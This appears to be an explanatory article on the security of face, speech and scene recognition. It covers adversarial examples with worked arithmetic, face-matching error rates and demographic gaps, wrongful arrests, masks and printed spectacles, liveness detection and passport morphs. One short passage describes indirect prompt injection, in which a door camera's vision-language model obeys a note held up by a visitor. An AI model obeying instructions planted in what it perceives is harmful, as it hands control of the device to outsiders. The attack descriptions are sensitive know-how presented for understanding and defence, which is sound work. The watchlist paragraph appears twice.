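# AI that recognises faces, language and surroundings, and the security problems it creates

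## How machines recognise faces, words and surroundings

Machine recognition turns a camera image, a sound recording, a text or a laser measurement into a judgement that a device can act on, such as that a face belongs to the owner, a sound is the word "stop" or a shape is a pedestrian. Nearly all current systems use neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Engineers set a network's internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. This creates a security problem when a phone, a lock or a car acts on a judgement that nobody checks, because an attacker can then influence what the device does by influencing the judgement.

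By 2026 these systems had become ordinary products. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists phone unlocking, payments, driving licences and border control among the uses of face verification, which compares one face with one claimed identity. Driverless taxis run in several metropolitan areas, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security). Front-door locks are a newer market. Lockly launched a face-recognition lock in June 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *Lockly Launches Zeno Series Smart Lock Featuring Facial Recognition*, 2026). In November Xiaomi presented one in China that opens in thirteen ways (Marteklas, *Trzynaście sposobów na wejście do domu*, 2026). A rival lock from SwitchBot has a list price of 339.99 euros.

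### From a face at the door to a turning bolt

When a resident comes home after dark to a door with such a lock, the scene is her face, the porch lamp and anything else in view. A sensor converts part of that scene into electrical measurements. SwitchBot's keypad projects about 30,000 infrared dots onto the face, computes a three-dimensional profile from them and opens the door in about 1.1 seconds. These figures come from the maker, and nobody had tested the lock independently when Schock (2026) reported them in November in *SwitchBot Lock Ultra Max*.

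An ordinary camera produces a digital signal, a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point, often in 256 steps. The lock's software finds the face in this grid, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which this alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things close together. Real face embeddings often have 128 or 512 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the lock stored (0.80, 0.30) when the resident registered her face, and tonight's image gives (0.77, 0.34), a distance of 0.05 from the stored point. A courier's face gives (0.20, 0.75), a distance of 0.75. If similarity is one minus distance, she scores 0.95 and the courier 0.25. The lock compares each score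 with a threshold, the similarity above which it declares a match. At a threshold of 0.60, the motor turns the bolt only for her. Some locks, such as the Philips model described in LiveNews.co.nz's *Philips smart lock DDL-507 brings facial recognition to Singapore homes* (2026), also keep a visual record of activity at the door.

Training gives the distances their meaning. Engineers train the network on a great many photographs labelled by person, using a loss function, a formula that yields a large number when two photographs of one person land far apart or two different people land close together. An algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats this millions of times. Nobody chooses what any single number in the embedding stands for. The resident does not have to be in the training data, because the network has learned a general way of placing faces and the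 lock needs only her stored point.

Machines recognise words and surroundings in much the same way. A language model places sentences of similar meaning near each other, and some networks, of which CLIP is the best known, place pictures and text in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog is close to the word "dog". Developers reuse these networks widely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that a weakness in a shared image network passes to every system built on it.

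### Why there is always an answer

A trained network will accept any grid of numbers of the right size. Many door cameras also sort what is in view into a few classes, such as person, animal, vehicle and parcel. The classifier scores each class and returns the one with the highest score, a rule that *EOOD* (2025) writes as an "arg max". It must therefore label a kite blowing across the porch as one of the four. A model should in principle be able to answer "I don't know", but most models in practical use cannot, according to Valdenegro-Toro's *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

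The answer can also come with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used simulated evolution to breed images, keeping those that a network for handwritten digits scored highest. This produced unrecognisable patterns that the network classed as digits with 99.99% confidence. However, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found that deeper networks trained on harder tasks tend to give lower confidence on unfamiliar images, partly because they filter for features useful to their own task. That result concerns images that nobody had designed to mislead. A model will often give low confidence on an odd input that turns up by accident, but someone who searches for an odd input with a high score can find one.

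Engineers can add a test that scores how familiar each input is and rejects those below a cut-off. The cut-off is typically set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so the test wrongly rejects the other 5%. It can also accept unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro shows a digit-recognition network that assigns high confidence to its answers for some pictures of clothing.

A face lock normally rejects a stranger because the stranger's point is too far from the resident's stored one. But the embedding step assigns a point to any image, including one of a poster, a rubber mask or a random pattern. If that point is close enough to the resident's, the lock opens.

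### Four places to interfere

A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an outsider can influence it. The system on the porch has four such points, and cars, phones and robots have them too.

An attacker can change the physical scene in front of a sensor without tampering with the device. Showing the sensor something false, such as a photograph or a mask, is called a presentation attack. In a subtler version, researchers printed patterned spectacle frames that could let the wearer evade a face recogniser or pass for somebody else.

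An attacker can leave the objects themselves unaltered and interfere with the light or sound reaching the sensor, by shining a beam into a camera, playing an inaudible tone into a microphone, or firing laser pulses into a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Li and colleagues classify such sensor attacks (spoofing and jamming) separately from inputs that exploit the model.

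An injection attack bypasses the real sensor by feeding false images or sound into the data stream. Li and colleagues describe a "human-in-the-middle" version that intercepts camera images before the operating system handles them. Checking for real skin in front of the lens doesn't prevent this, and encrypting the camera's cable doesn't stop someone from trying to fool the camera with a mask.

*The meaning of what is perceived.* Suppose the door camera sends its pictures to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A visitor holds up a written note. The camera captures it clearly and the model reads every word correctly, but there is a security problem if the model then obeys the note. This is a form of indirect prompt injection.

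All four operate while the system is running. An attacker with access to the training data can also do damage beforehand by planting examples that teach the network a hidden exception.

The effect of a successful interference depends on the stages that follow it. Khan and colleagues divide a self-driving car into perception, planning and control, and observe that each module relies on the output of the one before. Li and colleagues conclude that risk widens with capability. They put face-recognition door locks at the innermost layer, where an attacker can only target perception, while a robot that talks, plans and uses tools adds openings at every layer. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, write that "component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm", because an error has to survive sensor fusion (the combining of several sensors into one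 estimate), tracking and planning before a vehicle does anything dangerous. These claims are compatible. A car offers an attacker more ways in than a simple lock, but a false reading in a car must pass through several stages to cause harm, while a false match in the lock opens the door almost directly.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. Usually the alteration is small enough that a person would notice nothing or would not care. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the search for one its standard form:

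maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker picks the change δ from S, the set of allowed changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Engineers adjust θ during training to make the loss small, while the attacker leaves θ fixed and changes the input to make the loss large.

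The smallest useful case fits on paper. Let an image have two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and let a classifier compute the score

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂

and answer "resident" when s is above zero, "stranger" otherwise. A stranger's image is (0.50, 0.40). The score is 1.00 − 1.20 = −0.20, so the door stays shut. Now allow a change of at most 0.05 per pixel. The first weight is positive, so the attacker raises x₁ to 0.55. The second is negative, so the attacker lowers x₂ to 0.35. The new score is 1.10 − 1.05 = +0.05, and the answer flips to "resident". In terms of the formula, the usual logistic loss, log(1 + eˢ) for a stranger, has gone from 0.60 to 0.72, the highest value available within the limit. There are four ways to move both pixels by the full 0.05 and only this one changes the answer, which is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

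The score rose by 0.25, which is ε (0.05) times the average size of a weight (2.5) times the number of pixels (2). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation on this product in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With 10,000 pixels and weights of the same average size, a change of 0.00001 per pixel would raise the score by the same amount. Changes too small to matter individually add up because they all move the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested this on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. After they shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, it got 99% wrong, although people could still read the digits. A shift about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, gave their demonstration picture.

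It is still unclear whether this is the whole explanation. Some mathematicians have proved that adversarial examples must exist for any classifier when the images of each class are spread smoothly enough over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that condition on the same pictures at several resolutions. Real image classes were tightly bunched, and more so at higher resolution, so the proofs do not apply to them. Attacks still became easier as resolution increased. Forcing one particular wrong answer required only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference shrank as the images grew. This is a problem for face-recognition locks, because an intruder needs the network to return one specific person.

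The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate the worst δ for each training image and then adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered image. Models that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on small colour photographs against the team's strongest white-box attacks. The method usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The guide also reports that one research team designed attacks that got past 13 published defences.

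### What the attacker knows, and how to count successes

The two-pixel example is a white-box attack, because the attacker must know the model's internal parameters, the weights 2 and −3, to pick the right direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters. If the system reports its score, the attacker can change one pixel at a time and watch which way the score moves. If it reports only "open" or "shut", the attacker can still search for the boundary between the two. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A lock that pauses after a few failures would make that very slow, but the attacker can instead build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. It often does, because different networks learn similar boundaries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network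 but not its parameters. White-box results are best read as a worst case. They are useful for testing a defence but are a poor guide to what a burglar will do.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result under the stated test conditions. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it for classifiers as the percentage of all adversarial examples that succeed. The rate depends heavily on the test conditions. If a model misreads 20 of 100 images before an attack and 60 after it, including the original 20, the rate over all images is 60%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images the model first got right, which gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. Retries matter even more, because an attack that works one time in ten succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026)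 argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rankings of attacks and systems are based on mismatched measurements like these.

Outside the laboratory, attackers have mostly used methods that need no mathematics. NIST reports that ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, played videos of others or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. NIST also cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of computing an optimal perturbation δ.

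### When the recogniser is right

The problems so far involve someone deceiving a recogniser. A second problem arises when the recogniser works perfectly and its owner uses it on people who never agreed to it. For example, the owner can identify someone by searching for their face in a database of many people.

*Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) follows a parcel courier. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, and a growing number of those doors have a camera that can store her face, recognise her next time and let the householder type in a name. Plaintiffs in three proposed class actions in the United States, one against Amazon and two against Google, allege that this creates faceprints of couriers, neighbours and passers-by without consent. The courts have yet to decide. Both companies say the data is protected, and both have switched the feature off in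 Illinois, where the law on biometric consent is strictest. Apple has also entered the market with home cameras and door locks, as Low (2026) reported in October in *Apple debuts the Apple Home Collection of smart devices*. Its cameras can recognise familiar faces too.

Solving one of these problems can make the other worse. A network that recognises people despite disguises and altered images keeps burglars out, but it also leaves the courier with no way to avoid recognition. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* treats adversarial changes as both threat and defence because an alteration that counts as an attack on a lock may be the only protection for someone walking past a camera.

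## How face matching works and how often it errs

The lock in the earlier example compares one face with one stored point. A police force may use much the same method to compare one face with 12 million. A false match rate that is excellent for the lock can be too high for the police search to be useful.

### From a picture to a score

A matcher finds and aligns a face using a detection network that returns the face's position and a few landmarks. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, used five landmarks (usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) to rotate and scale every face into a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Their network then reduced the crop's roughly 37,600 colour values to an embedding of 512 numbers in 9 to 15 milliseconds. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, describes the same sequence in commercial products. Some products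 add an attack detector and a quality check that rejects bad photographs.

The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers in two embeddings, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The resident's stored embedding (0.80, 0.30) and tonight's (0.77, 0.34) have a cosine similarity of 0.998. The resident's stored embedding and the courier's (0.20, 0.75) have a similarity of 0.58.

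The earlier example, which subtracted distance from one, gave 0.95 and 0.25 for the same points. A threshold therefore applies only to the algorithm it was chosen for. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72 and one from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, since photographs of two different people would score that high less than once in two million comparisons. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pair.

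### What the ArcFace margin does

ArcFace is a loss function for training the embedding network. During training, each person in the training set has a "centre", a direction around which that person's photographs should gather. Let θ_y be the angle between a photograph's embedding and the right person's centre, and θ_j the angle to the centre of some other person j. The loss for one photograph is

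L = −log( A / (A + B) )

where A = e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) and B is the sum of e^(s·cos θ_j) over all the other people. The fraction works like the probability that the network assigns to the right person. Deng and colleagues set the scale s to 64 and the margin m to 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees.

Suppose there are only two people, and a photograph lies 40° from its own centre and 60° from the other. Without the margin, the exponents are 64 × 0.766 = 49 and 64 × 0.5 = 32. The loss is about 0.00000004, so training has almost nothing to correct, although 40° is a loose fit. The margin adds 28.6° to the first angle, so the formula treats 40° as 68.6°. The first exponent falls to 23.3 and the loss rises to 8.7. The loss becomes small only when the photograph is more than 28.6° closer to its own centre than to the other.

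Training therefore continues until each person's photographs form a tight group with a clear gap around it. The gap matters because a network that only just separates the people it was trained on is likely to mistake one stranger for another. In the team's runs, the angle to the correct centre fell from about 90° to about 30°. After training, developers discard the centres and the margin and keep only the network.

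In one comparison, ArcFace classified 99.53% of pairs correctly on an easy test set, 95.56% on a set with large differences in pose and 95.15% on one with large age gaps. CosFace, a rival method that puts the margin on the cosine instead of the angle, reached 99.51%, 95.44% and 94.56%. Accuracy depended far more on the difficulty of the photographs than on the choice of method. ArcFace dates from January 2018 and still serves as a baseline. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023), for instance, used ArcFace to train a model and then analysed that model's demographic biases.

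### Verification, identification and four error rates

Verification checks one claimed identity, while identification searches many stored faces, called the gallery. Each task has two kinds of error:

| Task | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | False match rate (FMR): share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold | False non-match rate (FNMR): share of comparisons between images of the same person that fall below it |
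| Identification | False positive identification rate (FPIR): share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anybody at or above the threshold | False negative identification rate (FNIR): share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them |

The system's owner chooses the threshold. Raising it reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, so neither error rate means much alone. A system that rejected everyone would have a false match rate of zero. Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, and warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

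Some searches have no threshold. In what Grother calls investigation mode, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight most similar faces, however low their scores. If the person isn't in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and it is up to a human to reject them.

### Why large searches produce false hits

Suppose a search is for someone who is not in a gallery of N people. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^N, which gives

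FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

A false match rate that suits a phone is too high for searching a national database. With 12 million people in the database, a rate of one in a million produces an average of 12 false matches per search, and the chance of at least one is 99.999%. At one in a billion, that chance falls to about 1.2%.

When N × FMR is much smaller than one, the formula gives roughly N × FMR. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 would trigger an alarm, or five people a day if 10,000 visit daily.

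The formula assumes that every comparison carries the same risk and that one false match does not make another more likely. Neither assumption holds for real faces. Someone whose twin is in the gallery has a much higher risk of a false match than someone without a twin there. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, and NIST (2022) separately tested whether algorithms can tell twins apart. A bad photograph can also score too high against many people at once.

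This clustering concentrates the false hits in fewer searches. In an extreme case, where the average false match rate is one in a million but a tenth of searches produce all the false matches, only that tenth would return a false hit, instead of practically every search. The formula would then overstate how many searches go wrong and understate the risk to the people involved.

Some search software is designed to depart from the formula. According to Grother, the false positive rate of some algorithms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. The formula predicts about ten times as many false hits for ten times as many people. An algorithm could keep the rate constant by rescaling its scores to the size of the gallery. So measuring a search system's error rate requires search tests, and one-to-one results give only a rough estimate.

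### Ten wanted people in a crowd of 100,000

Even a low false positive rate can leave most alerts wrong. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist of 1,000. The system detects 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, the rate the formula gives for a list that size when the false match rate is one in a million. It therefore produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

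Suppose 100,000 people walk past a face matching system and ten of them are on its watchlist. If the system detects 90% of those on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 8% of its alerts are right. Perfect detection would add one more true alert. If nobody on the list walks past, every alert is false. For half the alerts to be right, the false alert rate would have to fall to 0.009%. That would require a higher match threshold, and the system would then probably miss more of the ten.

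The US Federal Trade Commission found that a face recognition system used in the shops of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had "generated thousands of false-positive matches". In December 2023, the commission banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

### What NIST's tests show

NIST tests developers' software as a black box, using photographs that the developers cannot see. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* ran algorithms submitted in November 2018 on frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and "wild" images taken in uncontrolled conditions. NIST (2021) added two travel tests. In one, the software searches visa-style portraits for a match to a photograph from an airport immigration lane. In the other, the photograph comes from a kiosk for registered travellers.

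ID Tech, a trade news site, reported that in NIST's 2021 results, Idemia's search algorithm missed 0.16% of people in a mugshot gallery of 1.6 million and 0.35% in a visa-border gallery of the same size. NIST had set the threshold to allow false hits in 0.3% of searches, which works out to about one false match in 530 million comparisons. By February 2023, Idemia had reached 99.88% accuracy in the test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. CloudWalk, a Chinese developer, led on profile, visa-border and kiosk photographs.

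The best systems have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot and visa-border searches, with over 40% fewer visa-border errors than its 2025 entry. Errors were already so rare that a 40% cut, even from the 2021 level, would prevent errors in only about 1.4 searches per thousand. Harder photographs leave more room for improvement. Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported that one developer's new version made 66.6% fewer errors than the old one in searches with full-profile mugshots, but only 6.9% fewer in kiosk verification.

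Products further down the rankings are noticeably less accurate. In NIST's verification results of March 2026, Iris ID's algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of matching pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. It ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Buyers also need to know which version they are being offered, because an update can change an algorithm's ranking. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reported that an update to the Onfido algorithm, owned by the identity company Entrust, moved it from 289th to 178th place on visa-border photographs.

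Grother also tested ten algorithms on photographs of himself. He put his 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs. Searches with a shadowed picture from 2003 and a full-profile picture from 2014 both ranked him first with a high score. But another photograph did not bring him into the top 50, and with yet another, only one algorithm found him, in 15th place. These photographs show only one man, so the results illustrate how much performance can vary but don't give an error rate.

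His general answer is that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the gallery holds a fairly recent picture of the person, and the search image is unmanipulated and reasonably good. A search for a visa applicant can meet all these conditions, but a search for a shoplifter filmed by a ceiling camera often won't.

### Age, small faces and turned heads

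Faces change fastest in adolescence. In a NIST test with 3.8 million searches of a 1.6-million-person gallery, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It was most accurate for people whose stored photograph was taken between the ages of 30 and 60. Grother notes that some other algorithms did much better, so these error rates do not represent the limit of the technology.

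A poor image causes missed matches and can also cause false ones. Grother shows that faces of only 32 by 24 pixels can score high against the wrong person, and that both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera. A tiny, blurred face still gets an embedding, which may lie close to those of other people. Lowering the threshold to compensate for bad footage makes false matches more likely. Grother recommends keeping such images out of the network.

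### Which groups get the false matches

A single false match rate is an average that hides large differences between people. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* summarises a December 2019 NIST study that tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. False match rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young.

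Newer software still has these gaps. Grother gives figures for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, which used one threshold worldwide, intended to give a false match rate of about one in 33,000. When the two people compared shared a country, sex and age group, the rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A relative or neighbour of similar age who tries to unlock a phone will usually belong to the same group as its owner, so these rates matter more to a household than the worldwide average.

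Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This suggests that differences in false match rates between groups depend at least partly on how developers train their networks.

The make-up of the gallery can widen the gap further. Grother gives the example of an invented gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the first group, one in 10 million within the second and zero between them. A search for someone from the first group produces 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for someone from the second produces 0.008. If each group undergoes 1,000 searches, the first has 200 false matches and the second has 8, so the group that makes up a fifth of the gallery accounts for 96% of the errors.

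NIST also found differences between groups in real searches. It set each algorithm's threshold so that about 2 in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery gave a false hit. At that setting, one algorithm gave false hits in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women. To address such differences, a system's owner first has to measure errors by group. The owner can then raise the threshold until false hits are rare enough for the worst-affected group, which causes more misses for everyone, or buy an algorithm with smaller differences.

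### Wrongful arrests

In the United States, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have involved face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Police in Jacksonville Beach arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but the software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect. He was later cleared and is now suing. A search by officers in nearby Jacksonville led to the arrest of another innocent man, who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by court order, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match by police in North Dakota, according to McConvey (2026), in *False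 FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

These cases have less to do with the algorithm's accuracy than with what officers did with its output. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) faults the police for treating candidates as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, rather than as leads to investigate. An investigative search returns somebody even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Adding a threshold offers limited protection if the operator can change it. In the Clearview AI procedure that Grother describes, an investigator who gets no result can lower the threshold and search again.

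A second look by a human is a weaker check than it seems. The software has already picked the most similar faces out of perhaps millions, so an officer learns very little from finding the resemblance striking, or from a witness picking that person out of a set of photographs. Grother adds that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, rushed or untrained. They can do better than software at telling twins apart and at ruling someone out by a small feature, such as a mark present in only one of the photographs. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face should decide whether the match is correct.

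Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the department's policy treated matches only as leads. The ruling does not decide the case.

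The known cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the number of searches police have run and the number of wrong leads they dropped before making an arrest.

### Why accuracy says little about attackers

NIST measures false matches by comparing photographs of different people who were not trying to pass for one another. A rate of one in a million therefore applies to a random stranger who shows the camera their own face, but an attacker can choose which face to show. By the search formula, someone who searches a million faces for a double of the resident has a 63% chance of finding at least one the lock would accept.

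Copying the resident's own face is usually easier than finding someone who happens to look like them. The fraudsters who targeted ID.me, for example, did not rely on a chance resemblance. A printed photograph of the resident doesn't count as a false match in an accuracy test, because it shows the right person and a good matcher should score it high. The better a matcher copes with age, shadow and odd angles, the more readily it may accept a mediocre copy. Pictures are also easy to get. Grother points to social media, weddings and company websites as sources, whereas a usable fingerprint or iris image is much harder to obtain.

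An attacker who is already in a police or border gallery may instead try to lower their match score so that the search misses them. A miss rate measured on cooperative travellers doesn't show how often this would work. NIST therefore tests the detection of presentation attacks and morphs (images blended from two faces) separately from recognition, so a high recognition rank doesn't show that a product can detect either.

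## False faces shown to a camera or inserted behind it

A face matcher will accept a good picture of the resident, so developers add liveness detection, a separate test of whether a living person is in front of the camera.

An attacker can try to pass both tests with a presentation attack, which shows a false face to the camera, or an injection attack, which inserts one behind the lens. In a presentation attack, the false face must remain convincing under the actual lighting and through the camera's optics and sensor. The practical choice depends largely on who controls the device. A burglar can reach only the outside of someone else's lock, while a fraudster opening a bank account online can alter his own phone or computer as he likes.

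### Prints, screens, masks and spectacles

A photograph is the cheapest false face. In *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, Raha and Chae (2025) recorded the common low-cost attacks for 60 people: pictures on plain and glossy paper, video on a phone or tablet, and a printed face wrapped around a mannequin's head. Wrapping gives the picture some of the curvature a flat print lacks.

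Latex and silicone masks are harder to detect, but they cost far more and are imperfect copies. In a test that Raha and Chae cite, custom silicone masks fooled three face-recognition networks in 22.6%, 42.1% and 57.9% of attempts.

An adversarial accessory, such as the patterned spectacle frames mentioned earlier, leaves most of the attacker's face in view. In the formula for adversarial examples, the set S of allowed changes usually permits a tiny change to every pixel, but for spectacles it permits any printable colour only where the frames are. The pattern also has to keep working as the wearer's head moves and the light changes, which makes it harder to design than a change to a stored image. Liveness detection is little help against this attack because a live person is wearing the spectacles.

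The attacker may want to be recognised as a particular person (impersonation) or only to avoid being recognised as himself, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation. Obfuscation is normally easier because any wrong result is enough.

### What a liveness detector looks for

Paper and screens leave visible traces in a camera's image. Ink covers a narrower range of colours than skin, glossy paper reflects lamps, and a screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's grid to produce wavy bands. Engineers train a network to tell real faces from copies using labelled pictures of both. Raha and Chae also left a margin around each face so the edge of the paper or screen would often be visible.

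Their network is small, with about 170,000 parameters, and its average error on their own recordings was 2.7%. That figure is a weak guide to its performance elsewhere, because the test images showed only ten people and the team filmed everybody indoors with one model of tablet. An attacker might also hide the edge by holding the picture closer.

A face recognition system can use depth to tell a flat copy of a face from a real head. A lock that projects infrared dots measures depth directly, while other systems estimate it from an ordinary picture, which is less reliable. A mask has roughly the right depth, so some researchers instead look for a pulse by detecting the slight changes in skin colour caused by each heartbeat. Raha and Chae cite a 2018 network that estimated both depth and pulse. On two collections of videos it had not trained on, its average error was 27.6% and 28.4%, compared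 with 50% for guessing.

Active liveness detection requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A photograph can't blink, and a prepared video will probably show the wrong movement if the system chooses its request at random. Passive liveness detection only analyses pictures that the camera has already taken, so it is quicker for the user.

### How often liveness detection fails

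A liveness detector can miss an attack or reject a genuine user. In technical reports, the rates of these errors are called APCER and BPCER, respectively. As with face matching, a stricter setting misses fewer attacks but rejects more genuine users.

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine commercial passive products rejected genuine users. They tested the products on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of phone. Each vendor had set its product to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with a member of staff guiding the volunteer, seven of the nine products kept false rejections below 3% on every phone. That number fell to four when volunteers followed on-screen instructions alone and the app took the picture automatically, and to one in near-darkness.

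The phone mattered too. One product rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A statistical model fitted to all the results predicts that a typical product's false rejection rate would rise from 1.4% in office light to 5.4% in low light.

Howard and colleagues did not test any attacks, so their results do not show how many impostors each product would accept. But a bank that turns away many of its customers in the evening has a reason to loosen the setting, which lets more false faces through.

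The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measures how often liveness detection systems miss attacks and reject genuine users in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Companies submit products, and DHS publishes the results under anonymous labels. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and twelve passive systems. Eight of the twelve passive systems met the rally's limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one met the limit for missed attacks. Paravision has identified itself as the maker of that system, which missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds on average.

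Three of the six active systems met the limit for missed attacks. One of them missed none but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the permitted 5%. Idemia's active system missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and each check took 23 seconds.

These results are good by the standards of the field, but the error rates are much higher than those of face matching. At a miss rate of 1.7%, an attacker with 40 independent tries has about an even chance of passing the liveness test at least once, although the false face must also match the right person. A limit on retries therefore matters as much as a small improvement in the detector.

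### Why one passport photograph can match two people

A morph corrupts the stored photograph that the camera's picture is later compared with. Suppose a man wanted by the police plans to cross a border with automatic passport gates. An accomplice who looks somewhat like him applies for a passport with a picture blended from both their faces. The clerk sees a reasonable likeness of the applicant and approves it. The passport is genuine, and the wanted man can try to walk through the gate with it.

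This can work because the morph's embedding can be close to both men's. Suppose the threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.60 and the two men's embeddings are 80° apart. Their similarity is 0.17, so they don't match each other. If the morph's embedding lies halfway between them, it is 40° from each, a similarity of 0.77, and the passport matches both men. A threshold above 0.77 would stop this morph, but it could also reject honest travellers whose passport photographs are several years old.

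Morphs often fail to match both of the people whose faces they blend. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, made 100 digital morphs with an open-source tool and tested them on five face matchers. At a threshold loose enough to accept 5% of comparisons between strangers, the share that matched both people was zero for two matchers, 4% and 5% for two others, and 29.5% for the fifth. An attacker can improve the odds by using better software and an accomplice who looks more like him.

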